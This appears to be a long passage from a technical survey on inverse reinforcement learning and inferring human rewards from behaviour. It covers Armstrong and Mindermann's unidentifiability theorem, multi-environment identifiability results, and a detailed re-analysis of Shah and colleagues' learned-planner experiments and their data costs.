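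Other recent work has used the large dataset to look for better or more readable theories. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) searched automatically for short formulas and found a version of prospect theory that predicts the majority's choice in 82.4% of problems, essentially the same accuracy as Peterson and colleagues' learned curves. The ten thousand problems helped find the formula, which can be used without a neural network. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) extends Bourgin and colleagues' method to gambles described in words, with 20,000 simulated choices from BEAST as one source of training data.

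*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trained a language model to reason in words about what people would choose. Prospect theory came up in its reasoning on 113 problems and expected utility theory on 19. This is only weak evidence for prospect theory, since the model had very likely already been trained on text about it.

All of these models also learn the habits of the people who answered the questions. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* contrasts the online workers behind choices13k with the 446 people in the laboratory experiments for the 2015 competition. A free network cannot distinguish general features of human choice from features specific to people who were paid 75 cents and a small bonus to choose between gambles online.

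The larger limit is that all this evidence concerns one-off gambles. Participants don't have to plan over time, so the results don't show how much data a network would need to learn how people plan a journey or a thesis. The payoffs are also on the screen, so there are no hidden rewards to infer. For example, most people turn down an even chance of winning or losing 100 dollars. A financial adviser would need to know whether they are making a mistake or really would mind the loss that much, but a network can predict their choice very well without distinguishing between the two.

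## Can behaviour alone separate goals from biases?

The adviser could watch the client turn down a thousand more gambles and still not know whether the client was making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every possible reward function fits any person's behaviour, however much of it an observer sees. The observer can narrow the choice only by assuming something about how the person plans. Some assumptions remove much of the ambiguity, while others that sound helpful remove almost none.

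### A planner for every reward

The theorem gives the observer every advantage. The observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy $\pi$, so watching for longer would add nothing. Even so, for any reward function $R$ there is a planner $p$ such that

$$p(R) = \pi$$

To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. At the junction, this describes a woman who turns right no matter what she wants, so she could love the restaurant, hate it or have no interest in food.

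That planner is easy to dismiss because nobody completely ignores what they want. Two demonstrators with opposite rewards are a harder case. One wants $r$ and always takes the best action for $r$, and the other wants $-r$ and always takes the worst action for $-r$, so they behave identically.

| Reward | Value of right | Value of left | Rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 9 | 8 | Take the highest | Right |
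| $-r$ | −9 | −8 | Take the lowest | Right |

Random errors don't distinguish the two women. Under noisy rationality, choice probabilities depend only on $\beta Q$, and $(-\beta)(-Q) = \beta Q$. The first woman, with values $Q$ and $\beta = 1$, and the second, with values $-Q$ and $\beta = -1$, therefore both turn right 73% of the time. Longer plans don't distinguish them either, because if $Q$ solves the Bellman equation for $r$, then $-Q$ solves it for $-r$ with a minimum in place of the maximum. The two women behave identically in every state, but an assistant that maximised $-r$ would take the first woman to the place she likes least.

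Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example in which neither explanation is perverse. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win, given the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and believe from his confidence that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and Alice acts sensibly under either. We could probably tell which she had by watching her play other hands, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we would already be assuming a great deal about how she thinks.

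An assistant can't avoid the problem by hedging. Suppose turning one way is worth 1 and turning the other way is worth −1, and the assistant doesn't know which is which. If it turns right with probability $q$, its expected loss is $2(1-q)$ if right is better and $2q$ if left is better. Tossing a coin keeps the expected loss to 1 in either case, which is half the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem that no policy can guarantee a loss below half the maximum.

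### Does a preference for simple explanations help?

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this remedy by measuring the complexity of a planner and reward as the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Any such program also determines the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The programs for some absurd pairs are hardly longer than that. One such pair combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that maximizes immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 otherwise. Negating both the planner and the reward of the right pair adds only two minus signs to its program.

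They also conjecture that the right pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include all the person's biases in detail. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they are willing to pay for something. This effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and the planner would have to specify how much larger. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument, so the policy alone doesn't settle what belongs in the planner.

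Critics reply that this shows only that the right pair is complex. That pair could still be the shortest description of the policy if people act by pursuing what they want in a flawed way. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer, because each contains a description of the policy plus a little more. The critics add that the same argument would count against physics, where preferring simple laws works well even though a physicist could "explain" every event with a law stating that exactly those events happen.

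This reply weakens the conjecture, but it doesn't deal with the opposite pair. That pair's description is longer by only two minus signs, and a programming language with a built-in command for minimising costs might make $-r$ shorter to describe than $r$. The comparison with physics also has a limit. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the theorem's authors, points out that a physicist can use either of two theories that always make the same predictions. An assistant can't treat two such sets of preferences as interchangeable, because it has to act on one of them.

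Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the planner that ignores rewards, because that planner runs as fast as the policy. Limiting only the planner's complexity, or only the reward's, fails because each absurd pair has either a trivially simple planner or a trivially simple reward. So the small penalty on large weights in Shah and colleagues' code could not have solved the problem by itself.

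### Assuming that people are close to optimal

Assuming that the demonstrator is close to optimal excludes the opposite pair directly, because someone who always takes the worst action is as far from optimal as possible. Shah and colleagues tested how much their Algorithm 2 depends on this assumption by leaving out the steps that start it from an optimal planner. They then gave the inferred rewards to an optimal planner and measured how much of the achievable true reward it earned, averaged over 12 types of simulated demonstrator:

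| Training method | With the optimal starting point | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and rewards together | 86.4% | 2.6% |
| Planner and rewards in alternation | 85.0% | −3.9% |

A negative score means that pursuing the inferred rewards led to more penalties than gains. The 2.6% figure was the same for all 12 types, which suggests that the inferred rewards depended very little on the demonstrator.

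Yet the version that scored 2.6% was the best at predicting behaviour. Shah and colleagues moved the walls in the gridworlds, kept the rewards in place, and used each inferred planner and reward to predict the demonstrator's actions. Joint training without the starting point predicted 72.4% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% with it, and beat every other method for all 12 types of demonstrator. With an exact planner in place of the neural network, by contrast, the inferred rewards earned 98.1% of what was achievable, but the model predicted only 25.7% of the optimal demonstrator's actions. Guessing among the five actions would get 20%.

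This may be partly because several actions are often equally good, and a flexible network can learn which of them a demonstrator tends to pick. That improves its predictions without revealing anything about the rewards.

The deeper reason is that prediction tests the planner and reward only in combination. Let $g$ be any reversible way of recoding rewards. If the true planner is $D$, define a new one by

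$$D'(w, x) = D(w, g^{-1}(x))$$

This planner decodes the reward before using it, so $D'(w, g(r))$ equals $D(w, r)$ in every environment. The minus sign is one such code. Another could write 3 for the goal and 7 for every other cell, with a planner that heads for the 3. That model would predict the demonstrator perfectly in any new maze. The error appears only when someone gives the reward map to a different planner, such as an assistant that looks for high numbers. This is a serious problem for work with real people, because researchers can usually check only the predictions.

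The assumption also leaves open how close to optimal the person is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit by setting, for each of several imperfect demonstrators, an upper limit on how much reward that person could be losing compared with optimal behaviour. The observer keeps every reward function that satisfies all these limits, without assuming any formula for how people make mistakes.

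For example, suppose that the rewards for right and left are nonnegative and add up to 1. One demonstrator turns right 70% of the time and loses at most 0.3, and another turns right 90% of the time and loses at most 0.1. If left were better by $g$, the first would lose $0.7g$, which limits $g$ to 0.43, and the second would lose $0.9g$, which limits $g$ to 0.11. The observer still can't be certain that right is better, but an assistant that turns right will lose at most 0.11.

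Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. The set narrows towards rewards that make the right behaviour optimal if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to that behaviour and their limits are small. It can also do so when no demonstrator is close to optimal, if the demonstrators' different mistakes rule out enough wrong rewards. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which maximum-entropy methods, and methods that rank demonstrators by skill, remain wrong by a fixed amount while the possible error of Kim and colleagues' method shrinks towards zero.

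However, a reward that is equal everywhere passes every test, since nobody can lose anything under it, so the method needs another rule for choosing among the remaining rewards. More importantly, someone has to supply the limits, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem they can't come from the behaviour. If the observer sets a limit of 0.1 for the short-sighted woman who always turns left, but the restaurant is actually better by 0.3, the method will rule out her true reward.

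### What several environments add

If a person plans in the same way everywhere, observing her in many environments rules out some strange planners, such as one that turns right regardless of roadworks. But it can't distinguish a planner that maximises a reward from one that minimises the negative of that reward, because both adapt to roadworks in the same way.

The observer can exclude the minimiser only with some outside knowledge of the woman's planner or rewards. If she plans the same way everywhere, that knowledge carries over from one junction to the next, as it does in Algorithm 1.

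When the planner is known, extra environments can reveal much more about the reward. Suppose a café is worth 4 and a restaurant at the end of an empty street is worth 10. The woman is noisily rational with $\beta = 1$ and discounts by 0.9 for each step, so she values turning right at 9. A false reward that gives −9 for stepping into the street and 20 for the restaurant would produce the same behaviour, since −9 + 0.9 × 20 is also 9. Now suppose that roadworks send people back to the office without lunch on half of their attempts to turn right. Under the true reward, turning right is worth 4.5 and she still does it 62% of the time. Under the false reward, it is worth 0 and she would do it only 2% of the time.

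The observer can work out the true reward from the two environments. Let $x$ be the reward for the café, $y$ the reward for stepping into the street and $z$ the reward for the restaurant. The logarithm of the odds of turning right is 5 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second:

$$y + 0.9z - x = 5$$

$$y + 0.45z - x = 0.5$$

Subtracting gives $z = 10$, and then $x - y = 4$.

The general theory follows the same steps. Rawat and Rust explain that behaviour reveals only differences between the Q-values of the actions in a state, not their level. For a maximum-entropy planner with $\sigma = 1$, any reward that fits has the form

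$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

The observer knows $\pi$, $\gamma$ and $T$, but every choice of $V$ gives a reward that fits $\pi$, so one number per state remains free. A second environment gives another expression for the same reward. Setting the two expressions equal gives one equation for each state and action, with two unknown values per state. In a maze with 49 cells and five actions, that is 245 equations for 98 unknowns.

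The equations are not always different enough to determine the answer. If the second environment is a copy of the first, its equations add nothing. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition: the system must have rank $2|S|-1$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. The equations then determine everything except a constant added to every reward, which no behaviour of this kind could reveal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two environments with different transitions or discount factors are typically enough.

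An observer who can design the environments has an even easier task. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that an observer who can impose any transition probabilities needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to learn the reward as fully as theory allows. If the observer must choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

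Villin and colleagues turn this idea into a method for noisy demonstrators. The observer first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then requests each new demonstration in the environment that would reveal most about the parts that are still uncertain. They prove that the loss from planning with the inferred reward, even in the worst of these environments, eventually falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on the number of available environments. In an environment outside the set, some additional error can remain however many demonstrations the observer collects, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

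In a simulation with 100 random mazes, a version without the initial cycling did as well with 20 demonstrations as continual cycling did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the simulated demonstrator couldn't reach the goals. The demonstrator wandered at random there, so the observer inferred that no reachable cell was worth more than the others. But a real person might stand still or keep trying a blocked passage, and the observer would then infer that they liked being there.

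The guarantee assumes that the demonstrator is noisily rational in the maximum-entropy sense, that the observer knows $\beta$, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Villin and colleagues extend it to demonstrators who depart from this model, but with an extra error proportional to how suboptimal they are. The extended guarantee is therefore still useful when a person is slightly biased, but much less so when the bias is severe.

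The lunch example shows that an observer can assume the wrong planner and still fit behaviour in any number of environments. Suppose the woman discounts the restaurant by 0.5 for the extra step, while the observer assumes 0.9. If a right turn succeeds with probability $p$, the log-odds of her turning right are $5p - 4$. The observer's model gives $0.9pz - (x-y)$, which matches for every $p$ if the restaurant's value $z$ is about 5.6 and $x-y = 4$. Varying the severity of the roadworks therefore can't reveal the mistake. A restaurant two blocks away would reveal it, as the second noodle bar did for Algorithm 2, so the kind of variation matters more than the number of environments.

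For some biases, no variation of this kind is enough to separate them from goals. Biechy and colleagues prove that if a bias distorts a user's actions in a fixed way, an observer may be unable to tell biased and unbiased users apart by their actions, even across different environments. A bias that depends on the user's beliefs, such as confirmation bias, is easier to detect if the observer can intervene. In their model, it is enough to set the rewards to zero for a while, because a lean towards one option then can't come from wanting its reward. But the observer knows these rewards from having set them, so the method provides the known rewards that Algorithm 1 requires rather than removing the need for them.

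Sometimes an observer can neither intervene nor get a second environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, suggest planning with the average of the rewards that fit the behaviour. Picking one of these rewards arbitrarily is too optimistic. In the lunch example, an assistant that plans with the reward penalising steps into the street goes left once the roadworks start, while one that plans with the true reward goes right. Preparing for the worst of the rewards can be too cautious. The average has to be taken over a limited range of rewards, usually with equal weight for all rewards between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this choice favours some policies before the observer has seen any behaviour, and their version corrects for that. The assistant then has a defensible way to act, although the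 true reward is still unknown.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

All these results hold only if the demonstrator's planner stays the same, but a person's planner changes while they are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what an observer can infer from two kinds of learner, assuming that both make fewer mistakes with experience.

The first kind is a no-regret learner, whose average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can find out what the learner likes best simply by assuming it is whatever they chose last time. In a repeated choice between fixed options, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the learner's. But no method is guaranteed to recover the rest of the reward. Someone who tries a café and a sandwich bar a few times, then eats at a restaurant every day, may never reveal which of the other two they prefer.

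The second kind settles into noisy rationality as their estimates of the rewards improve. An observer who knows $\beta$ can then infer the gaps in value from how often this person chooses each option, as with the woman's 100 lunches. Suppose the restaurant is better than the café by 1 and $\beta$ is 1. A newcomer chooses at random for 100 lunches, then picks the restaurant 73% of the time. An observer who counts every lunch would estimate the gap at 0.89 after 1,000 lunches and 0.99 after 10,000, because the later choices increasingly outnumber the early random ones.

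Both results depend on the behaviour the demonstrator settles into after learning. A newcomer who settles on a slow route to work and never tries another fits neither description. An observer who waits for the early mistakes to stop will wrongly conclude that the newcomer prefers the slow route.

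## Does a learned planner recover rewards better than an assumed one?

An observer who knows some of the rewards, or who can assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal, may be able to learn the planner, but assuming one could still work better. The main experiment comparing the two approaches is still the one Shah and colleagues published in 2019. Their learned planners beat their assumed planners, but they concluded that this gain was "dwarfed" by the loss from planning with a neural network at all. Their results support that conclusion only for demonstrators whose choices aren't noisy.

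### The demonstrators and the score

Shah and colleagues generated random 14×14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. A simulated demonstrator could move in four directions or stay put, and a move sometimes failed and carried it sideways. There were six kinds of demonstrator:

- an optimal one;
- a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, like Alice and Beth;
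- a myopic one, which looked only a few steps ahead;
- an overconfident one, which overrated the chance that its moves would work and so walked close to penalties;
- an underconfident one, which took long detours around penalties it would probably never have hit.

Each kind also had a noisy version, which applied the exponential formula of noisy rationality to its own biased Q-values, making twelve demonstrators in total. The observer saw each one's whole policy, meaning what it would do in every square.

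The score is again the percentage of the achievable true reward that a perfect planner earns when it plans with the inferred rewards. A random reward would score about zero because the reward functions were roughly symmetric, as Shah told Filan. Each score is an average over ten runs with different random seeds.

### Four planners in one network

Shah and colleagues used the same value iteration network for the learned and assumed planners, and varied whose behaviour it learned from. A network that plans badly will infer rewards badly, whatever the assumption about the demonstrator. Comparing a learned network with an exact formula therefore wouldn't have shown whether a difference came from the learning or from the network's poor planning. To assume noisy rationality, they trained the network to imitate simulated noisily rational demonstrators, froze it, and used it to infer the real demonstrator's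 rewards. They did the same with simulated optimal demonstrators to assume optimality.

The first column of scores is theirs. The other two average their results separately for demonstrators without and with noise.

| Planner | All twelve | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, some rewards known (Algorithm 1) | 89.5% | 87% | 92% |
| Learned from an optimal start (Algorithm 2, joint training) | 86.4% | 87% | 86% |
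| Assumed noisily rational | 79.7% | 75% | 85% |
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% | 87% | 47% |

So with the network held fixed, learning the planner did better than assuming either of the usual models. (Algorithm 2 needs its optimal start for this, since without it the score falls to almost nothing.)

Most of the gain came from finding out whether the demonstrator was noisy. An observer who knew only that, and assumed optimality for the six demonstrators without noise and noisy rationality for the six with it, would average 85.7%, less than one point below Algorithm 2. This fits Shah and colleagues' own description of their results, in which the learning methods tended to match the better of the two assumptions.

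Algorithm 2 and the network that assumed optimality are identical up to the final step, in which Algorithm 2 trains the planner and the rewards jointly, so comparing their scores shows the effect of that step. For demonstrators without noise, joint training added less than half a point, even though all the biases were there to be learned.

Algorithm 1 scored 98.5% on the noisy naive demonstrator and 98.8% on the noisy sophisticated one, while the network that assumed noisy rationality scored 77.3% and 74.5%. Hyperbolic discounting can shrink the gaps between Q-values, which makes noisy choices more random, so Algorithm 1 may have learned how erratic these demonstrators were more than how they discounted. On the versions without noise, which are a cleaner test, it scored 91.1% and 91.8%, four to five points above the network that assumed optimality. This is modest evidence that it learned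 something about hyperbolic discounting itself.

On the other ten demonstrators, Algorithm 1 averaged slightly less than Algorithm 2, although it had known rewards to learn from. This surprised Shah, who told Filan that he had expected the known rewards to help much more. The paper attributes the result to Algorithm 2 starting at an optimal planner, which is close to the truth for most of these demonstrators, while Algorithm 1 starts from nothing. An observer could combine the two by starting from an optimal planner and then training on the known rewards.

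Using one network throughout handicaps the assumed planners. Someone who assumes noisy rationality can compute the formula directly, and Shah acknowledged to Filan that an observer who did this "would do better" than the network that had learned to imitate it. The 79.7% therefore isn't a fair estimate of what noisy rationality can achieve.

### Exact against approximate planning

To find out how much the network itself worsened their results, Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner, which learned nothing about the demonstrator, and inferred rewards by gradient descent through that planner. Ordinary value iteration isn't differentiable, so they used soft value iteration, which replaces the maximum over actions with the soft maximum from maximum-entropy planning.

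It scored 98.1% on the optimal demonstrator. The paper's word "dwarfed" rests on comparing this with 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 86.2% for Algorithm 2. The 86.2% appears to be a mistake. In the paper's full table, that score belongs to a variant that alternates between training the planner and the rewards. Algorithm 2, as the paper defines it, trains them jointly and scored 88.5%. The correction narrows the gap from about 12 points to about 10, which doesn't change the argument.

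The network scored 87.3% on the same demonstrator when it assumed optimality, which is a better measure of how much using the network lowers the score. In this comparison, neither planner has a bias to learn and both start from roughly the right assumption, so the difference of about 11 points comes from the network.

But an optimal demonstrator is the one case in which learning a bias can't help. The full table includes the exact planner's scores on all twelve:

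| Demonstrator | Exact planner, no noise | Algorithm 1, no noise | Exact planner, noise | Algorithm 1, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1% | 86.9% | 8.7% | 91.4% |
| Naive | 96.1% | 91.1% | 47.7% | 98.5% |
| Sophisticated | 96.7% | 91.8% | 48.0% | 98.8% |
| Myopic | 87.5% | 81.0% | 83.4% | 95.6% |
| Overconfident | 97.5% | 82.1% | 8.7% | 79.2% |
| Underconfident | 98.9% | 86.7% | 92.1% | 91.2% |
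| Average | 96% | 87% | 48% | 92% |

Without noise, the paper's conclusion holds up well. The exact planner was the wrong model for five of these six demonstrators, yet it beat both Algorithm 1 and Algorithm 2 on every one. For biased but consistent demonstrators, an observer would have done better to ignore the biases and assume exact planning.

With noise, the result reverses, and the wrong assumption loses far more reward than using a network does. The exact planner averaged 48%, against 92% for Algorithm 1, and on two demonstrators it did little better than a random reward. Over all twelve demonstrators, it averaged 71.9%, below both learned planners and the network that assumed noisy rationality.

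The exact planner's failures probably have little to do with its being exact. On the noisy demonstrators its scores follow those of the network that assumed optimality, which got 8.5% on the noisily rational demonstrator and 86.7% on the noisy underconfident one. A perfect planner mixes several actions only when they are equally good. If a demonstrator stays on its favourite square 40% of the time and wanders off in one of the four directions otherwise, an observer who expects near-perfect planning will tend to conclude that the square is worth hardly more than its neighbours. (Why this ruins inference for some noisy demonstrators and barely matters for the underconfident one isn't obvious.)

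The paper gives no score for an exact planner that assumes noisy rationality, which is the alternative to learning that most people would use. As a very rough guess, if exact planning added the same 11 points to noisy rationality's 79.7% as it did for the optimal demonstrator, the total would be about 91%, level with Algorithm 1. So these results can't settle whether someone should learn a planner with this network or assume noisy rationality and compute it exactly.

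In a footnote, Chan and colleagues describe the benefit that Shah and colleagues found over noisy rationality as very limited, and they repeat the explanation that the network was brittle. Their own observers, which planned exactly in small environments and knew the correct bias, did far better than observers that assumed noisy rationality. This suggests that a learned planner would help if it were accurate enough, but the result is an upper limit on the benefit because none of these observers had to learn a bias from behaviour. The two studies also used different measures. Log loss heavily penalizes confident errors, while the percentage that Shah and colleagues used does not penalize most errors.

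### What the score rewards

Filan suggested that the percentage was a strict test, since a perfect planner will exploit any mistake in the inferred reward. Shah thought it was strict in one way and lenient in another. He said that finding the square with the highest reward mattered most in these grids.

The reason is that the agent can stay where it is. A square it crosses pays once, while the square it settles on pays at every step from then on. Suppose the best square is worth 1 and lies ten steps away, and a square worth 0.5 lies halfway along one of the shortest routes. Take the discount factor of 0.95 that Schwarzer and colleagues list for this benchmark, and ignore slips and time limits. Settling on the best square earns

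$$\sum_{t=10}^{\infty} 0.95^t = \frac{0.95^{10}}{1-0.95} \approx 12.0$$

Crossing the square with the smaller reward on the way adds 0.5 × 0.95⁵, or about 0.4. An observer who finds the best square but knows nothing about the other still earns at least 97% of the maximum. An observer who mistakes the square with the smaller reward for the best one will stop there and earn 7.7, or 63% of the maximum.

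This explains why biases mattered so little when there was no noise. A naive discounter may linger at a temptation and an underconfident demonstrator may take a longer route, but most of their policies still lead to the best square. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that this is why assuming optimality did so well. It also fits the exact planner's one weaker result, 87.5% on the myopic demonstrator, which ignores the best square when it is too far away.

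A car can therefore score well even when the reward function it was given is poorly inferred. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues ran a second inference method and compared the inferred reward with the true one by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two rewards weigh everything in the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated. For a driver who planned seven steps ahead, the similarity was only 0.35, yet a car that maximised the inferred reward earned 0.856 on a scale of true reward normalised in much the same way as the percentages above. For a driver who planned three steps ahead, the similarity was far higher, at 0.999, but the car earned only slightly more, at 0.939.

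This leniency matters because inferred rewards are meant to be used in new situations. An assistant that knows only someone's favourite restaurant has no basis for choosing another when it closes. Shah and colleagues moved the walls in a further test, but they measured how well each planner and reward predicted the demonstrator's actions. They could have given the inferred rewards to a perfect planner in the altered grids, or removed the best square and scored what was left. Either would have been a harder test of the rewards, and might have favoured the learned planners more, because an observer who ignored the demonstrator's biases would have had more chances to go wrong.

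### Why the network lost accuracy

One likely cause is that the network planned only ten steps ahead. Agents in Shah and colleagues' grids could move in only four directions, so opposite corners were 26 moves apart, and walls made many trips longer. Tamar and colleagues' network planned twenty steps ahead on larger 16×16 grids, where agents could also move diagonally and opposite corners of an empty grid were 15 moves apart.

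A short planning horizon is especially harmful when the observer infers rewards by backpropagating through the network. If a demonstrator sets off towards a square 14 steps away, beyond the horizon, gradient descent can fit the first few moves only by placing a false reward nearby.

Tamar and colleagues had already described an alternative to adding iterations, a hierarchical version that first plans on a half-resolution copy of the map and then passes the result to the full-sized planner. With ten iterations, it succeeded on 99% of 16×16 maps, almost exactly the plain network's success rate with twenty.

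The design of the layers mattered too. Shah told Filan that the trained network "started working much better" once he added the extra convolution layer that optimal planning required. He discovered the layer was missing because the network was clearly learning badly. A smaller fault could have gone unnoticed and affected the published results. Shah also thought the final network could only approximate the demonstrators' biases, though it could get very close.

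Walls are a third possible cause, because VINs handle them badly. Ishida and Henriques found that in their mazes the network often got stuck at a point where it favoured staying still. In Shah and colleagues' grids, up to half the squares could be walls. The tests in which VINs came close to perfect also had a single goal, so the network only needed to find the direction to it. With seven rewards of different sizes, it has to get the values roughly right to choose between them.

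The strongest evidence that the network was the bottleneck comes from Schwarzer and colleagues, who reran this benchmark over 30 trials, using as much of the original code as possible. Their own method, which uses no planner, came close to the maximum score for every type of demonstrator, including the myopic ones. The demonstrators' behaviour must therefore have contained nearly all the information needed for the maximum score, which Algorithm 1 failed to extract.

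Some of Algorithm 1's shortfall, however, may come from not having learned what reward maps look like, rather than from its planning. A network trained on thousands of these maps also learns their patterns, for example that all but seven squares have zero reward. When Algorithm 1 inferred the rewards, it allowed any value in any square and didn't penalize implausible ones. Adding this knowledge would be much easier than building a better planner.

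### Newer planners and real people

Shah and colleagues expected their algorithms to improve as differentiable planners did. Those planners have since improved greatly, and Wang and colleagues have trained one with 5,000 layers, but nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with the newer planners. Schwarzer and colleagues' rerun kept the original network for Algorithm 1 and still used simulated demonstrators.

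No one appears to have repeated it with real people either. Scoring the result would be hard because, as Chan and colleagues point out, researchers would have to work out the person's true rewards from what the person does or reports. If they misunderstand the person's biases, the rewards they score against will contain the same mistake as the inference they are checking.

One way around this is to give people a goal and hide it from the observer, as Hong and colleagues did with the landing pad in Lunar Lander. A proper repetition would have to go further by learning the planner from some of the players' landings, using it to recover goals absent from those landings, and comparing the results with those of an exact noisily rational model.

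The most recent work with real people learns part of a planner but measures something other than how well it recovers rewards. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people steering a pedestrian across a road in a simulator and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their method fits one reward function and several policies. Each policy counts rewards explicitly over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for all later rewards. A second network sets each policy's weight in each situation, so the model can represent the same person as looking far ahead on an empty road and only a little way ahead in traffic.

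They compared this with a standard method that assumes people plan over the full horizon, using road layouts and traffic scenarios that neither method was trained on. Inferring the planning depth instead raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 54.9% to 64.7% for pedestrians and from 62.9% to 71.8% for drivers. The inferred depth also correlated with self-reported anxiety and impulsivity, which suggests that it reflects real differences between people.

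These are solid gains in prediction, but they don't show whether a learned planner recovers rewards better. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the method that best predicted demonstrators' actions was one of the worst at recovering their rewards. Kim and colleagues predicted people's actions better by modelling their foresight, but report that the reward they inferred was consistent with the one from the standard method.

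## How many demonstrations and environments are needed?

Repeating the comparison with real people would require a large number of demonstrations. Shah and colleagues gave every method 8,000, each from a different grid. Algorithm 1 learned the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000. Algorithm 2 received no rewards for the 8,000 demonstrations, but it also had 7,000 policies from a simulated optimal planner, which require no human demonstrations.

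Each demonstration was a full policy, which gives the demonstrator's choice in every open square rather than only along one path. The grids had 196 squares, at least half of them open, so one policy provides at least 98 of these choices and 7,000 policies provide at least 686,000.

### The cost in human time

Suppose a person looks at a square on a map and says which way they would go. At one second per answer, 686,000 answers would take about 190 hours, or nearly five full-time weeks. At five seconds, which seems more realistic for a map with seven rewards and penalties, they would take about 950 hours, or five and a half months full-time. Both timings are invented to give a sense of scale.

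A person whose choices are noisy would take even longer. In the experiment, the observer saw a noisy demonstrator's exact choice probabilities, but it would have to estimate a person's from repeated choices. Estimating a probability near 50% with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 100 choices, and collecting that many for every square would take 19,000 hours instead of 190. A network wouldn't need that precision everywhere, because it combines evidence from similar squares, but how much less it would need is unknown.

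Shah and colleagues say that their algorithms could easily work with recorded paths instead of full policies. If a person walked one ten-move path in each of the 7,000 grids, they would make 70,000 choices, which would take about 19 hours at one second each. That would be tedious but feasible. Shah and colleagues didn't test whether this would be enough data, and the paths would leave most of each grid unlabelled, including the squares near penalties that a cautious person never enters. The Lunar Lander players whose beliefs Reddy and colleagues inferred played only 45 rounds each without help, and playing 7,000 would take about 156 times as long.

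Full policies also become impractical when decisions depend on more than location. Rawat and Rust describe what the mathematician Richard Bellman called the curse of dimensionality, which is that a grid with $N$ points in each of $d$ dimensions has $N^d$ states. If the demonstrator's choices also depended on hunger and the time of day, each with 14 levels, each grid would have 38,416 states instead of 196.

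Shah and colleagues used 7,000 policies in every experiment, so their results don't show how many are needed to learn a planner. They might have scored as well with 800, or much better with 80,000.

The 7,000 policies are also mostly a one-time requirement. Once Algorithm 1 had learned the planner, it inferred the rewards in each remaining grid from a single policy. An observer who assumes noisy rationality with a known $\beta$ skips learning the planner and needs behaviour only from the person and environment whose rewards are to be inferred.

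### Learning to plan from fewer maps

Tests of differentiable planners on their own give a better idea of how performance changes with the amount of data. Tamar and colleagues trained their VIN on 5,000 random maps with seven shortest paths on each, or 35,000 paths in total. On 16×16 grids, they also tried smaller shares of the data, both with the usual design and with separate weights for each iteration:

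| Training data used | Success with shared weights | Success with separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.2% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 99.4% | 95.2% |
| 100% | 99.3% | 95.6% |

With a fifth of the data, equivalent to 7,000 paths, the ordinary VIN lost about one percentage point, while the version with separate weights lost almost four.

Sharing weights helps because it leaves far fewer weights to learn. The planning layers had ten channels, each with a 3×3 filter for the reward map and another for the value map, for a total of 180 weights. Using separate weights for each of 20 iterations would require 3,600. The ordinary VIN learns one planning step and repeats it, so every move in the training data helps train the same 180 weights.

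Most of the network's weights, more than 4,000, were in the layers that turned the picture into a reward map, and harder pictures need more data. For the photographs of Mars, Tamar and colleagues used 10,000 images, twice as many as for the simple maps, and the VIN still succeeded less often.

They could also use far fewer maps when they supplied part of the planner themselves. For a task of pushing a particle around obstacles to a goal, they had only 200 training maps, so they initialized the filters to the discounted probabilities of moving in each direction. On new maps, the particle ended an average of 0.35 from the goal, compared with 0.59 for a reactive network.

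In *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) trained VINs on 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes, with 1 or 16 paths in each, and tested them on 10 unseen mazes. The VINs did not generalise. Yang and colleagues blame the mazes' long, winding corridors and the small amount of data.

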